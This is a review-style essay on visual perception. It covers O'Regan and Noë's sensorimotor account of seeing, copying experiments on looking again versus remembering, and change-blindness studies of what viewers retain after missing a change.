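O'Regan and Noë's clearest example is a straight line. When someone looks at the middle of a long horizontal line, such as the top edge of a wall, its image forms an arc on the retina that passes through the fovea. When the person looks up to a point above the line, the image moves to a different, smaller arc. The pattern of activity in the visual cortex changes even more, because far more of the cortex serves the fovea than the edges of the retina. The pattern is at first fat in the middle and tapered toward the ends, then thin and banana-shaped, but the line looks straight both times.

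On the traditional view, the brain must correct this distortion. It needs a process that turns the banana back into something that matches the first pattern, and another place to hold the corrected version.

Now suppose the person moves their eyes along the line instead. If the line is infinitely long and uniform, its image slides along itself and falls on the same receptors as before. The brain therefore gets the same signals as before, however it processes them.

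This holds for any wiring between the eye and the brain. If the line falls on receptors 3, 17 and 40, a scrambled optic nerve might send their signals to three scattered spots in the cortex that look nothing like a line. After the eye moves along the line, the same receptors still respond and the same three spots are still active. After the eye moves upward, other receptors respond and other spots are active. In symbols, if *S* is the set of receptors that respond and *f* is the code that turns it into brain activity, a movement along the line leaves *S* unchanged, so *f*(*S*) is also unchanged for every possible *f*. A brain could therefore learn to recognize straight lines by how eye movements affect its activity, even if that activity never forms a straight pattern.

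One kind of movement would not be enough to identify a straight line for certain. A person standing inside a large hoop at eye level could look all the way along it, and the same receptors would respond throughout, even though the hoop is curved. They would have to raise or lower their head to detect the curve. This fits O'Regan and Noë's view that a shape consists of the laws covering all the possible movements.

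The example shows that the brain can see a straight line without a straight picture of it, but it still needs internal states. To use the rule, the brain has to register that the eyes moved and that its own activity stayed the same, so it must carry something over from before the movement to after it. It must also have stored the rule. O'Regan and Noë themselves say that the brain has extracted and recorded such laws, though they reject the idea that it stores a copy of the scene.

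### Does seeing depend on mastery?

O'Regan and Noë support their view with an experiment in which O'Regan and Nazir asked people to tell apart three unfamiliar symbols that looked like Chinese characters. Each symbol disappeared as soon as the person's eyes moved from its middle. People needed hundreds of trials to learn the three symbols, and often failed to recognise them afterwards when they appeared half a degree away from the practised position. This suggests that people normally use eye movements when they learn a shape.

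But people can see things that appear too briefly for them to move their eyes. For example, they can find a target picture in a stream of pictures shown for only 125 milliseconds each. O'Regan and Noë reply that viewers may recognise familiar things from a few telling features, without seeing them in the normal sense. In *Précis of Action In Perception*, Noë (2008) accepts that people can see something in a time too short for any movement, but says that seeing requires an understanding of how movement would affect the senses, whether or not the person moves.

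Distorting goggles can disrupt a person's understanding of how movement changes what the eyes receive, while leaving the eyes in working order. Noë (2006), in *Précis of Action in Perception*, describes someone who wore prism glasses in an experiment by Kohler. Whenever he moved his head, walls slanted, trucks bent and the road arched like a wave. People who wear such glasses for long enough get used to them, and when they take them off, their vision is disrupted again, although their eyes now receive exactly what they received before the experiment. Noë concludes that seeing depends on knowing how movement changes the input. The reports support that conclusion, but they aren't evidence against internal models. A brain that built a model of the room from what the eyes send it would also need to know how head movements shift the image, and it would build a distorted model if it used the wrong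 rules.

O'Regan and Noë describe their account as a general framework that connects results from different fields and makes some old problems disappear. They think no single experiment could verify it, and they do not claim that such experiments test it in the usual sense.

### Detail that is within reach

Noë developed this account to explain how people can experience detail that they aren't attending to. He discusses one of O'Regan's demonstrations, in which a woman stands beside a car in a busy street and the car slowly turns from red to blue. Viewers who don't attend to the colour miss the change, so in some sense they don't experience the colour. But they never have the impression of a colourless car or a blank patch in the picture. Noë asks what their sense of the car's colour consists in, if they aren't seeing it.

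He thinks the same question arises for ordinary objects. A tomato on a table looks whole, although its back is out of sight. A plate seen at an angle looks round, although its outline is an ellipse. In *Perception, Attention and the Grand Illusion* (2000), Noë and O'Regan give the example of a cat behind a picket fence. Only strips of the cat are visible, but people experience a cat without having to work out that one is there.

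In each case, Noë answers that people experience the hidden part as something they have access to. They know in a practical way that a step to one side would bring more of the cat into view, or that a glance at the car would reveal its colour. *Sensorimotor Expectations and the Visual Field* sums up his view with a phrase from his 2012 book, saying that the unseen sides of things appear in experience "as accessible". So the viewer can have a sense of the car's colour without storing it, because the colour is there to be seen and the viewer is able to look.

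However, knowing where to find something is not enough to make people feel that they see it, as with a hallway they know is outside the door. Noë and O'Regan explain the difference between the hallway and the cat by the kind of access people have to each. A blink or a small head movement changes the sensory input a person gets from the cat but not from the hallway, so the person is aware of the hallway in thought but not in vision.

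The boundary between what is visually present and what is present only to thought is hard to fix. Noë says that access to the front of a tomato differs only in degree from access to its back. In 2000, he and O'Regan used the room behind the viewer's head as an example of something present only to thought, but in a 2021 paper Noë says that a person looking at a tomato also has a visual sense of the space behind their head. If access comes in degrees, the theory needs an account of how much access makes a thing visually present. Unattended detail in plain view is an easier case than the hallway, because every blink and eye movement affects the light a person receives from it.

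### From storage to experience

The outside memory began as an idea about storage. In 1992 O'Regan combined it with the claim that the richness of vision is a kind of illusion. He was less sure of that claim in *No evidence for neural filling-in* (1998), where he wrote that vision was perhaps not an illusion but was at any rate not pictorial. By 2000 he and Noë had dropped the claim, arguing that people believe only that they have access to the detail, and that this belief is correct.

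In 2001 they went beyond the earlier claim about how much the brain stores. They made the stronger claim that activity in internal representations does not produce the experience of seeing, however many representations the brain stores. On their view, the experience consists in exploring the scene with mastery of the relevant laws and using that mastery in thought and action.

O'Regan and Noë's main argument for this view comes from the difficulty of explaining experience by brain processes, not from change blindness. They say that even if neuroscientists found the brain process that goes with every visual experience, such as a particular rhythm of firing, they would still have to explain why that rhythm comes with experience there when it occurs elsewhere without any. A detailed picture in the visual cortex would raise the same problem. They also argue that a map in the brain can't explain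 why experience seems spread out in space just by being spread out itself. Similarly, a computer doesn't need little letters inside it to put letters on the screen.

The point about letters is a good reason to doubt that the brain needs a picture to see a scene as extended. But a computer does need some internal state that determines which letters appear, and the comparison gives no reason to think the brain can do without one. The argument about the rhythm also applies to O'Regan and Noë's own account, since a critic can ask why exploring a scene with mastery should feel like anything. They answer that little is left to explain after explaining the exploration, the mastery and how both are used in thought and planning. Many philosophers would disagree, and their objections bear on every theory of what experience is.

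Rensink makes the claim about storage but not the one about experience. He thinks people form representations only as they need them, but he leaves open whether the short-lived, unattended ones contribute to experience. One can also make the claim about experience without the one about storage. Noë considers it very likely that the brain contains internal representations, and denies only that perceiving consists in building them. If experiments showed that people remember a great deal of each scene they look at, he could accept the finding and still say that the experience lies in exploring the scene.

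## When people look again instead of remembering

O'Regan proposed that people can look at the world again instead of remembering it. Someone who wonders about the mug on the desk could do either. The flicker experiments don't show which they would choose, because a viewer could find the change only by remembering the earlier picture. To measure the choice, researchers need a task that people can do either way, and since the 1990s they have mostly asked people to copy something.

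### Copying a pattern of blocks

In *Memory Representations in Natural Tasks*, Ballard, Hayhoe and Pelz (1995) report that people copying a pattern of coloured blocks use as little memory as they can. Ballard, Hayhoe and colleagues (1997) describe the task in *Deictic codes for the embodiment of cognition*. The computer screen showed the pattern to copy (the model), a resource area with loose blocks, and a workspace where participants assembled the copy. They moved the blocks with a mouse while a tracker recorded their gaze. The model stayed in view throughout, and the only instruction was to work as fast as possible.

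A person who memorised two blocks at a time could copy an eight-block pattern with four looks at the model, but participants sometimes fixated on it as many as 18 times. Most often they looked at the model, picked up a block, looked at the model again and then put the block down. Ballard and colleagues infer that the first look was for the block's colour and the second for its position. If so, participants who had just looked at a block to learn its colour looked back a second or two later to learn where it went.

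Participants could have remembered more of the pattern. *Visual Representations in a Natural Visuo-motor Task* (Pelz, 1995) describes a preliminary experiment in which people studied a pattern and copied it after it had disappeared. They made few errors with patterns of up to four blocks. Pelz also ran the copying task with real blocks on a board, and his 14 participants looked at the model an average of 1.51 times per block. They remembered some of the pattern as they went along, since they looked at it 2.0 times on average for the first block and only 1.2 times for the last.

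Ballard and colleagues tested whether the extra looks were related to memory, or whether people glanced at the model just because the eyes move faster than the hand and they had time to spare. They made all the blocks one colour, which let people remember several blocks together as a shape. Looks at the model fell from 1.3 per block to 0.7, although the hand had as much to do as before.

People might also remember the blocks well enough but look back to make sure. Ballard and colleagues reject this explanation because participants looked less often (1.0 times per block) when the model and the copy were 70 degrees apart. They argue that an unreliable memory would need more checking after a longer shift of gaze. But people may check an uncertain memory when a glance is enough and trust it when they have to turn their head, so the result doesn't rule out checking.

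### Changing the blocks during the copying

Ballard and colleagues also changed the colour of an uncopied block during the participant's saccade toward the model. If participants were about to copy that block but had not yet picked up one to match it, they looked at the model only about 50 milliseconds longer than usual. They had already looked at the model several times, but apparently had not remembered the block's colour. If they were already holding a block of the old colour, they looked 129 milliseconds longer. Even then, they were mostly unaware of the change. They usually found a neighbouring block in the model that matched the one they were holding, and placed theirs in the corresponding position in the copy.

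Only three people took part in that experiment, but *Task Constraints in Visual Working Memory* (Hayhoe, Bensinger and Ballard, 1998) reports further results from the same method. Fixations lasted longer when the block that the eyes were heading for changed, and how much longer depended on the stage of the task. They grew longer still when other blocks changed as well, so people must have remembered something about the pattern as a whole. Fixation length also showed effects of the changes that were missing from people's reports.

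These participants missed changes to things they were looking straight at and needed for the task. The pedestrians who registered only "construction worker" missed the switch to another man, and someone checking a block's position can likewise miss a change in its colour. *Trade-offs between gaze and working memory use* reports an experiment in which people sorted objects whose features sometimes changed. It similarly concludes that people's change blindness depended on the task, because the task affected what they stored.

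### Making it harder to look

Ballard and colleagues suggest that people keep looking because holding a colour in memory takes effort, while a glance takes a fraction of a second. If they are right, people should remember more when looking takes more time or effort.

Researchers can make looking again harder by moving the model further away or adding a delay. In a virtual reality study, Draschkow, Kallmayer and Nobre (2021) found that people stored more in memory when the model was further away. Somai, Schut and van der Stigchel (2020), in *Evidence for the world as an external memory*, made people wait for the model to appear each time they wanted to see it, and found that they looked less often and for longer. Melnik, Schüler and colleagues (2018), in *The World as an External Memory*, also used a delay, with a model made of LEGO blocks.

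The most detailed figures come from two experiments in *Just-in-Time Encoding Into Visual Working Memory Is Contingent Upon Constant Availability* by Hoogerbrugge, Strauch and colleagues (2024). In the first, 23 people copied six black shapes from a grid on the left of the screen to one on the right. When the left grid was always visible, they typically inspected it 7.66 times per trial and placed 0.80 shapes correctly per inspection. After some inspections they placed nothing, and the researchers suspect they were planning or checking which shapes remained.

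The model then disappeared for two, three or four seconds out of every six. People made more fixations each time they looked, so they were probably trying to take in more, but it didn't help much. Even when the model was hidden two thirds of the time, they still typically placed only 0.97 shapes per inspection.

The effect was much larger in the second experiment. The model appeared only after the participant had looked at its location for about two seconds, and then stayed for as long as they kept looking. The 15 participants typically placed 1.35 shapes per inspection without the delay and between 2.41 and 2.68 with it. It made no difference whether the delay was fixed or varied unpredictably. People may have stored so little in the first experiment because they could study the model for only a few seconds before it vanished.

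In the second experiment, people also took longer to finish when there was a delay, even with the waiting time subtracted. The typical time rose from 15.5 seconds to more than 20, because people spent longer both studying the model and building the copy. They also made more mistakes. The slowdown bears on a result that surprised Ballard and colleagues in the original block experiment. People who had been told to hurry looked twice per block, which took three seconds, even though placing a block from memory took one and a half. But the shorter time leaves out any time spent memorising the block earlier. If memorising is slow, looking twice may not have taken much longer overall.

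Koolhaas, Zack and colleagues (2025), in *The cost-based balancing of sampling versus remembering in a naturalistic task*, tried to separate the burden of looking from the burden of remembering. Their 27 participants used a tablet to pick ten items from a shop, and could see only the shopping list or the shop at any one time. In one version, they waited five seconds before each look at the list. In another, they waited five seconds before each return to the shop, which slowed every round trip just as much but also made them hold the items in mind during the wait. They remembered more per visit with either delay than without one. The delay before the shop had a smaller effect, as one would expect if people take both burdens into account.

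### Looking again with something still in memory

A person who copies one block per look in these experiments may have more than one block in memory, because people may look again before they run out of things they remember. Sahakian, Gayet and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Mountains of memory in a sea of uncertainty* by interrupting people just before they looked.

They ran the experiment online with 88 participants, who copied six coloured shapes from a four-by-four grid. They could not track anyone's eyes, so they made the screen black except for a round window that followed the mouse cursor. The window was large enough to show the whole model, but participants had to move it there. For half of the participants, each move had a one in six chance of being interrupted by a question before the model came into view. The other half got their questions just after a look. Participants had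 to choose which of two items belonged in a marked cell of the grid, and the question always concerned an item they had not yet copied.

The analysis of the questions covers the 80 people who were asked at least one in each version of the task. They chose correctly 73 per cent of the time when asked just before looking again and 82 per cent when asked just after a look. Guessing would have given 50 per cent.

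A crude correction for guessing gives an estimate of how much people remembered. If they either knew the answer or tossed a coin, a score of 73 per cent means they knew 46 per cent of the answers and guessed half of the other 54 per cent correctly. By the same calculation, they knew 64 per cent of the answers just after a look. In practice, memories can be partial, and someone who remembered only that the shape was red could often pick the right one. But remembering the colour would have helped with the copying too, so people went back to the model while they still remembered something useful.

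The questions might have led people to memorise more than usual, but Sahakian and colleagues told participants to concentrate on the copying and kept the questions rare and unpredictable. Most participants said afterwards that they had made little or no effort to prepare for them.

In another part of the experiment, the window took an extra 1.67 seconds to reach the model. Every participant did the task with and without this lag.

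| | No lag | Lag of 1.67 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Looks at the model per trial | 4.83 | 2.66 |
| Time per look | 3.09 s | 6.20 s |
| Wrong placements per trial | 1.18 | 2.22 |
| Correct placements in a row after a look | 1.32 | 2.00 |
| Attempts from the first mistake to the next look | 0.55 | 1.59 |
| Questions answered correctly before a look | 73% | 75% |
| Questions answered correctly after a look | 82% | 85% |

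With the lag, participants placed nearly twice as many items per look. They could have done this by memorising more or by acting on memories they would otherwise have checked. They seem to have done both, since the table shows that they got more items right in a row after each look and kept trying for longer after a mistake. With the lag, 40 per cent of these later attempts were correct, whereas pure guessing would have succeeded about 4 per cent of the time.

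The evidence that people memorised more is less secure than the main result. The lag had no clear effect on answers to the questions. The researchers think the questions were probably not sensitive enough to detect a small difference in memory. They reached the same conclusions when they counted only people who had answered at least five, or at least ten, questions in each version. They devised the two measures based on runs of placements only after the results from the questions were inconclusive. People did spend twice as long on each look, which suggests they were at least trying to memorise more.

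### How sure a person has to be

Sahakian and colleagues propose that people act on a memory only if their certainty about it reaches an "action threshold", which depends on how hard it is to look and what is at stake in acting. They compare memory to a partly flooded landscape where people use only the hills that rise above the water. When looking gets harder, the water level falls and people can use more hills.

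They give no formula, but a simplified illustration shows how such a threshold could work. Suppose a look costs *c* seconds and always gives the right answer, while a wrong placement wastes *w* seconds. A person thinks they know where a shape goes and is right with probability *p*. If they look first, they spend *c*. If they act from memory and turn out to be wrong, which happens with probability 1 − *p*, they lose *w* and then have to look anyway. Acting from memory is cheaper on average when

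(1 − *p*)(*w* + *c*) < *c*, which is the same as *p* > *w*/(*w* + *c*).

Suppose a wrong placement wastes 3 seconds and a look at the model takes half a second. The confidence threshold for placing a shape without looking is then 3/3.5, or about 0.86. With a lag of 1.67 seconds, a look takes 2.17 seconds and the threshold falls to 3/5.17, or about 0.58. Someone who is 70 per cent sure where the shape goes should check the model in the first case and place the shape without looking in the second, where they will be wrong three times in ten. The lag makes them look less and make more mistakes, even though they remember as much as before.

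The 3 seconds and the half second are made up, and nobody thinks people do this sum in their heads. The illustration also leaves out the effort of memorising, so it can't explain why people looked for longer each time when there was a lag.

The threshold could explain why working memory capacity is measured at about four items in laboratory tests, while people who are copying seem to use one or two. Even a faint memory improves someone's score on a memory test, because they must answer without looking again, whereas someone who is copying can ignore a faint memory and look at the original again.

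In *Action consequences guide the use of visual working memory* (2025), Sahakian and three of the same colleagues later varied the penalty for mistakes. After a wrong placement, people had to wait either half a second or five seconds. With the longer wait, they made fewer errors but looked at the model about as often. The researchers conclude that the longer wait made people more cautious about using what they remembered but did not lead them to memorise more. The formula correctly predicts fewer errors, since a larger *w* raises the threshold. But it wrongly predicts somewhat more looks, because a person who no longer trusts an uncertain memory has to check it.

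### People with better and worse memories

If people filled their working memory at each look, those with larger memories should copy more per look. Zheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating Memory Use*, tested this with 120 people. They first measured each person's capacity by showing six tilted bars for a fifth of a second and then, after a short blank, either the same bars or a set with one tilted differently. To estimate capacity, they took the share of changes a person caught, subtracted the share of unchanged trials on which the person reported a change, and multiplied the result by the number of bars. A person who caught 70 per cent of the changes and wrongly reported one on 20 per cent of the other trials would have a capacity of 6 × 0.5, or three bars.

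Sixty of the participants then copied patterns of bars without a time limit. Their capacity was almost unrelated to how many bars they copied per look, with correlations of 0.02 when the model was near and −0.02 when it was further away. The other 60 had 30 seconds per pattern. In this group, people with larger capacities copied fewer bars per look, with correlations of −0.31 and −0.50. They also varied less from one look to the next and kept more consistently to one bar at a time. Zheng and colleagues suggest that people with larger capacities are better at sticking to a strategy that works. They did not measure strategies directly, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that people store as much as they can.

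People differ in how they copy. In *Relying on the external world*, Böing, de Zwart and colleagues (2024) sorted 88 people by strategy. Many looked more than once per item and many memorised an item or two at a time, but few memorised three or more. How often people looked depended partly on whether they had started with the easy version of the task or the one with a delay, so habit plays a part. These habits may be quite stable. In *Stable Individual Differences in Strategic Visual Memory Use* (2026), Bissert, Koolhaas and colleagues had 30 people play two tablet games that involved finding the items on a list. Average study time per visit to the list ranged from about one second to about eleven, and people who studied longer in one game tended to do so in the other.

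Damage to memory makes people look more. Korsakoff syndrome is a severe memory disorder caused by a lack of thiamine (vitamin B1), usually after years of heavy drinking. In *Eye Movements as Proxy for Visual Working Memory Usage*, Böing, Ten Brink and colleagues (2023) compared 24 patients with 27 people of similar age who had no memory disorder. When the model they were copying was freely available, patients looked at it 2.14 times for each item they placed correctly, and the others 1.59 times. When everyone had to wait two seconds to see the model, the figures fell to 1.2 and 0.77. Even the patients looked less when they had to wait, but they made more mistakes and often ran out of time. Among the patients, scores on standard memory tests did not reliably predict how often a person looked.

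The patients' difficulties also show that the outside memory can't fully replace memory in the head. *Transsaccadic working memory in healthy ageing and neurodegenerative disease* (2026) points out that a person copying with the model in view still has to keep track of where things are each time their eyes move, even though looking often reduces how much they have to hold in memory. The paper suggests that this could explain constructional apraxia, a difficulty with copying and assembling things that can follow brain disease. Small tracking errors might add up over many eye movements, even in a patient who can hold a normal number of items in memory.

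### Why counting looks does not measure experience

The copying experiments support a modest version of O'Regan's idea. People use the scene as an outside memory, and they do so more when looking takes little time or effort. But they look again even when they could remember more, and often when they still remember what they saw. The number of items they copy per look depends on what they have in memory, how sure they are of it and how much time or effort a look takes.

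The number of items people copy per look does not tell us how much they experience. In the first experiment by Hoogerbrugge and colleagues, the model was always visible off to one side while people worked on their copy. In the one by Sahakian and colleagues, that part of the screen was black until the participant moved the window there. The two groups must have seen quite different things as they worked, yet both copied about one item per look. When the window lagged, people copied nearly twice as many items per look, but that is no reason to think the model looked twice as detailed to them.

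Hayhoe, Bensinger and Ballard had already found that people's eyes responded to changes they did not report. They suggest that conscious experience may reflect events over a longer time than a single fixation. Alternatively, participants may have seen the old colour perfectly well but not kept it in memory once they had turned to the block's position. We would expect people to look back equally often whether they experience the whole pattern at each glance or only the block they are attending to, because either way they would need to look again for a colour they hadn't kept in memory.

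## What the brain keeps when a change is missed

In the block-copying experiments, the eyes responded to colour changes that people did not report, so a viewer who misses a change may still have some trace of the old picture. Since about 2000, several groups of psychologists have tested what such viewers remember. Their answers differ, partly because people can miss a change for different reasons.

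### Four steps to noticing a change

Suppose someone swaps the lamp on a desk for a different lamp while a viewer's eyes are closed. No transient draws the viewer's attention to the lamp, so noticing the swap takes four steps:

1. The viewer encodes the old lamp, meaning that they take in enough about it to tell it from the new one.
2. They keep that information in memory until they need it.
3. They encode the new lamp.
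4. They compare the new lamp with what they remember of the old one.

If any step fails, the viewer reports no change. Someone who never looked at the lamp gives the same answer as someone who looked and forgot, or someone who could describe both lamps but never compared them.

An experiment that records only whether people notice changes can't distinguish viewers who differ in what they remember after missing one. If a viewer succeeds at each of the four steps 80 per cent of the time, given success at the earlier ones, they would notice 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41 per cent, of the changes. They would remember the old lamp 64 per cent of the time, including in about two in five of the cases where they miss the change. A second viewer who performs three of the steps perfectly but forgets the old lamp 59 per cent of the time would also notice 41 per cent of the changes, but would never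 remember the old lamp after missing one.

### Objects that people have not looked at yet

In *Accurate Visual Memory for Previously Attended Objects in Natural Scenes*, Hollingworth and Henderson (2002) controlled whether people had looked at an object before it changed. Twelve students viewed 36 computer-generated pictures of places such as offices and patios, each for 20 seconds, while a tracker recorded their eye movements. They were preparing for a memory test and also had to press a button if they noticed a change. One object in each picture, such as a notepad on a desk, was the target, but the students didn't know which.

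In some trials, after the student had looked at the notepad, the computer waited for a saccade toward a particular object on the other side of the picture. During that saccade, it replaced the notepad with a different kind of object or a different notepad. In other trials, it made the change before the student had looked at the notepad.

When students had not yet looked at the target, they reported 8.8 per cent of the changes into a different kind of object and 4.7 per cent of the changes into another object of the same kind. They also pressed the button for 9.1 per cent of the pictures in which nothing changed, so they were not really detecting these changes. This could be partly because the changes came early, before the students had spent much time looking at the picture. But even among the latest quarter of these changes, they detected only 13 per cent.

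When students had looked at the target before it changed, they noticed 51.1 per cent of the changes to a different kind of object and 28.4 per cent of the changes to another object of the same kind. They noticed more of the same-kind changes the longer they had looked at the target. Most earlier experimenters had not tracked people's eyes, so some of the changes their viewers missed may have been to things the viewers had not yet looked at, and such misses can't be used to judge how well people remember what they have looked at.

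### Detail that outlasts attention

The students noticed more than a quarter of the changes in which one notepad replaced another. They were no longer attending to the notepad when it changed, because attention moves to the target of a saccade before the eyes do. This result conflicts with Rensink's 2000 account, under which nobody should notice the replacement because the mental representation of an object breaks down into proto-objects as soon as attention leaves it.

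The results also count against a theory by David Irwin, one of the researchers behind the 1982 dot experiment. He held that people keep three or four recent objects in visual working memory until newer ones push them out. The students made an average of 4.7 fixations elsewhere between their last look at the target and the change. If Irwin were right, they should have noticed fewer changes after more of these fixations, but the number made no difference.

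In a second experiment, the target sometimes turned by 90 degrees. A rotated notepad is still the same notepad, so a viewer who had stored only its identity could not notice the change. Another 12 students noticed 29.2 per cent of the rotations and gave false alarms for 4.2 per cent of the unchanged pictures. This time there was a hint of the decline that Irwin's theory predicts, but only for rotations.

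Hollingworth and Henderson also tested memory directly. Students viewed a picture in which nothing changed. Between 5 and 30 minutes later, they saw it again alongside a version with a different target and had to pick the original. In a third experiment, students made a similar choice while still viewing the picture. As their eyes moved to another object, a speckled green rectangle covered the target, and they then saw two candidates for what it had covered.

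| | Different kind of object | Another object of the same kind | Same object rotated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes noticed, first experiment | 51.1% | 28.4% | – |
| Changes noticed, second experiment | – | 26.0% | 29.2% |
| Correct choices during viewing, third experiment | – | 86.9% | 81.9% |
| Correct choices 5–30 minutes later, first experiment | 93.1% | 80.6% | – |
| Correct choices 5–30 minutes later, second experiment | – | 80.6% | 81.9% |

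If people either knew the answer or guessed with a 50 per cent chance of being right, 86.9 per cent correct means that they knew it 74 per cent of the time, yet they noticed only about a quarter of the corresponding changes. The green rectangle helped by showing them which object to think about, and they no longer had to study for a memory test. Even so, the gap suggests that people often have the information they need to notice a change and don't use it. They also looked longer at some changed objects without reporting the change. When an object was replaced by another of the same kind and they didn't report it, they looked at the new object for 652 milliseconds on their first return, compared with 507 for an unchanged object.

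Hollingworth and Henderson think it unlikely that students memorised a description in words, such as "yellow lined notepad, long side toward the edge of the table". In the third experiment, students looked at the target for only about 0.7 seconds in total, and they could not know which object or which of its features would matter.

The same two researchers, Henderson and Hollingworth, tested whether people keep anything like an image. In *Global Transsaccadic Change Blindness During Scene Perception*, the experiment with the picture behind a fence, ten viewers noticed only 45 of 1,691 changes, although they knew exactly what kind of change to expect. The changes left properties such as shape and colour intact, and Henderson and Hollingworth conclude that people carry a more abstract record of such properties across saccades. Someone can remember which notepad lay on the desk and which way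 it faced without storing a point-by-point image of it.

### When new input disrupts the old memory

In 1997 Rensink and colleagues suggested that people miss changes because the new picture overwrites the old one. Beck and Levin tested a version of this idea in an experiment published in 2003. They showed people an array of objects, then the same array with one object replaced. Afterwards people could pick the new object out of a line-up, but not the one it had replaced.

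In another version, one object vanished and nothing took its place. People could then recognise the missing object if the rest of the array stayed exactly where it was, but they did poorly again if the whole array shifted slightly to the left or right. So they had evidently encoded the object, and new input disrupted their memory of it even when no new object appeared. Beck and Levin did not ask people whether they had noticed the change, so their experiment can't show what people remember after failing to notice one.

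People may also fail to recognise an old object because the new one interferes with their memory of it. *Memory error in recognizing a pre-change object* (2009) reports that when people chose the wrong object from a line-up, they tended to pick one that resembled the new object, even when they had had enough time to memorise the old one. The paper investigates whether the memory of the new object blocks access to the memory of the old one. Overwriting could produce the same errors, but only a blocked memory could be recovered with the right cue.

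### Remembering the old object and missing the change

In a street experiment published in 2002, Simons and three colleagues found that a direct question could help people recall an object whose removal they had not reported noticing. An experimenter carrying a red-and-white striped basketball asked pedestrians for directions to the campus gymnasium. While each pedestrian was giving directions, a group of people walked by and quietly took the ball. Most pedestrians did not report noticing the change. But when the experimenter asked directly what he had been carrying, most remembered a basketball and could describe its unusual pattern.

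Angelone, Levin and Simons (2003), in *The relationship between change detection and recognition of centrally attended objects in motion pictures*, found something similar with changes across a film cut. In almost all conditions, viewers who missed the change still recognised the old object more often than chance. They were also as accurate as viewers who noticed the change. If they had missed it because they forgot the old object, they should have been less accurate.

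People who missed a change of conversation partner did remember less. *Memory for centrally attended changing objects in an incidental real-world change detection paradigm* (Levin, Simons and colleagues, 2002) describes a study in which one experimenter replaced another and participants then viewed photographic line-ups. Those who had noticed the switch were better at recognising both experimenters. The researchers conclude that people who missed it had formed poor memories of the experimenters or could not retrieve them. This fits the earlier finding that a pedestrian may register little more about a stranger than "construction worker". Poor memory may explain why people miss a change of stranger, but those who fail to notice that a basketball has been taken may still remember it well.

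Even the basketball experiment doesn't prove that the pedestrians failed to compare two memories. The experimenter was still standing in front of them during the questions, so nobody tested whether they had stored how he looked without the ball. To demonstrate a comparison failure, researchers have to show that the same person stored both the old and the new state after missing a single change.

### Testing both memories at once

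Simons, Levin and a colleague ran such a test in 2004. Participants saw an array of four, six or eight line drawings for one second, a blank for about a third of a second, and then the array again for another second. In 90 per cent of trials, a new drawing replaced one of the old ones. The whole array also shifted slightly so the changed drawing would not stand out.

After each trial, participants answered three questions in random order. Each showed two drawings, and participants had to choose the one that had appeared in the trial. One question tested the old object, one the new object and one an object that had stayed the same. Participants then said whether they had noticed a change. The researchers encouraged them to say yes if they had any idea where a change had occurred, so that few half-noticed changes would be counted as missed.

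The first experiment had 17 participants. The researchers excluded one who had reported changes in 63 per cent of the trials that had no change. The other 16 reported about 66 per cent of the changes, from 86 per cent with four objects down to 48 per cent with eight. They also reported a change in about 19 per cent of the trials that had none.

When participants had missed the change, they chose the old object correctly 57.2 per cent of the time and the new one 73.4 per cent of the time. They got both right in 43.0 per cent of these trials. The researchers compared this last figure with chance, which they defined in two ways.

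If participants remember neither object, as the simpler definition says, they have to guess both times and should get both right in a quarter of the trials. They did far better than that. But this doesn't show that they remembered both objects, because someone who remembers only one will still guess the other correctly half the time.

The stricter definition assumes that people can remember either object but never both in the same trial. With the usual correction for guessing, participants remembered the old object in about 14 per cent of these trials and the new one in about 47 per cent. If *R*(old) and *R*(new) stand for these two shares, the share of trials with two correct answers should be

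*P* = ½ × [*R*(old) + *R*(new)] + ¼ × [1 − *R*(old) − *R*(new)].

The first part covers trials in which the person remembers one object and guesses the other, and the second covers trials in which they guess both. The researchers calculated this for each participant and got an average of 40.6 per cent. The actual figure of 43.0 per cent was reliably higher, so participants must sometimes have remembered both objects and still missed the change.

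The size of the excess gives a rough idea of how often participants remembered both objects. If a person remembers one object in each of two trials, they can expect to answer both questions correctly in one of those trials (½ + ½). If they remember both objects in one trial and neither in the other, they can expect to do so in 1¼ trials (1 + ¼). Each trial in which they remember both objects therefore adds a quarter of a trial to the number with two correct answers. An excess of 2.4 percentage points means that participants remembered both objects in roughly 9 per cent of the trials in which they missed the change.

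The experiment shows that comparison failures occur, but suggests that they were not the main cause of change blindness here. In about 86 per cent of the missed changes, participants could not recognise the old object except by guessing. They had only a second to take in up to eight drawings, whereas Hollingworth and Henderson's students had 20 seconds with each picture. Comparison failures may be more common when people have had time to form better memories.

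Participants may have neglected the changes because they were busy memorising drawings for the questions. In a second experiment, the researchers dropped the question about the unchanged object and told participants that the remaining questions would always be about the change. The 12 participants answered both correctly in 48.5 per cent of the missed trials, compared with 44.5 per cent under the strict definition of chance. By the same rough calculation, they remembered both objects in about 16 per cent of these trials.

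In a third experiment, people first said whether they had noticed a change and then answered the other questions. They again scored above chance as strictly defined, with 42.7 per cent against 40.3. But after missing a change they recognised the old object only 55.8 per cent of the time, down from 63.1 per cent in the second experiment, so their memory of it seems to have been fragile. The researchers accept that some participants may have half noticed changes they did not report. Participants who were more reluctant to report changes did not do better on the pairs of questions, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

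People may fail to compare an object's old and new versions because they don't know which object to check. In an experiment published in 2003, Hollingworth sometimes marked the relevant object after the change, so viewers needed to check only that one. They noticed more changes with the marker, and could have done so only if they still had some memory of the old object.

### Slow changes

A slow change has no interruption and no clear before and after. In *Memory representations during slow change blindness* (2024), Frey, Koenig and colleagues tested what people remember of such a change. Participants watched a 20-second video online of a scene in which a large area, such as the floor of a room, changed colour over 16 seconds. When the 417 participants in the second experiment were asked what had changed, only about 3 per cent mentioned the colour change or gave an answer that might have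 referred to it.

As soon as the video ended, a cover hid the area or the whole picture. The picture then returned, and people had to say whether the area was the same colour as just before the cover appeared. Some people saw a plain grey cover, which should leave short-lived visual memories largely intact. Others saw a busy cartoon, which should disrupt those memories.

After the grey cover, people answered "same" more often if the area had its final colour than if it had its initial one. After the cartoon, they accepted the two colours about equally often, but accepted a completely different one much less often. In another experiment, the colour stayed the same throughout the video, but people who saw the cartoon were about as likely to accept the true colour as a similar one that had never appeared.

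Frey and colleagues conclude that people have a precise memory of the last few moments and a more lasting memory that is too coarse to distinguish yellow from orange. The precise memory keeps updating as the colour shifts, so by the end it no longer holds the initial colour. People would miss the change even if they compared the two memories, so a failure to compare them may not explain this kind of change blindness. The evidence for two separate memories is not conclusive, because the difference between the effects of the two covers was statistically reliable in the first experiment but not the second. Frey and colleagues suggest testing a slow change between two very different colours. People could tell these apart from the lasting memory, so if they still missed the change, they had probably not compared the colours.

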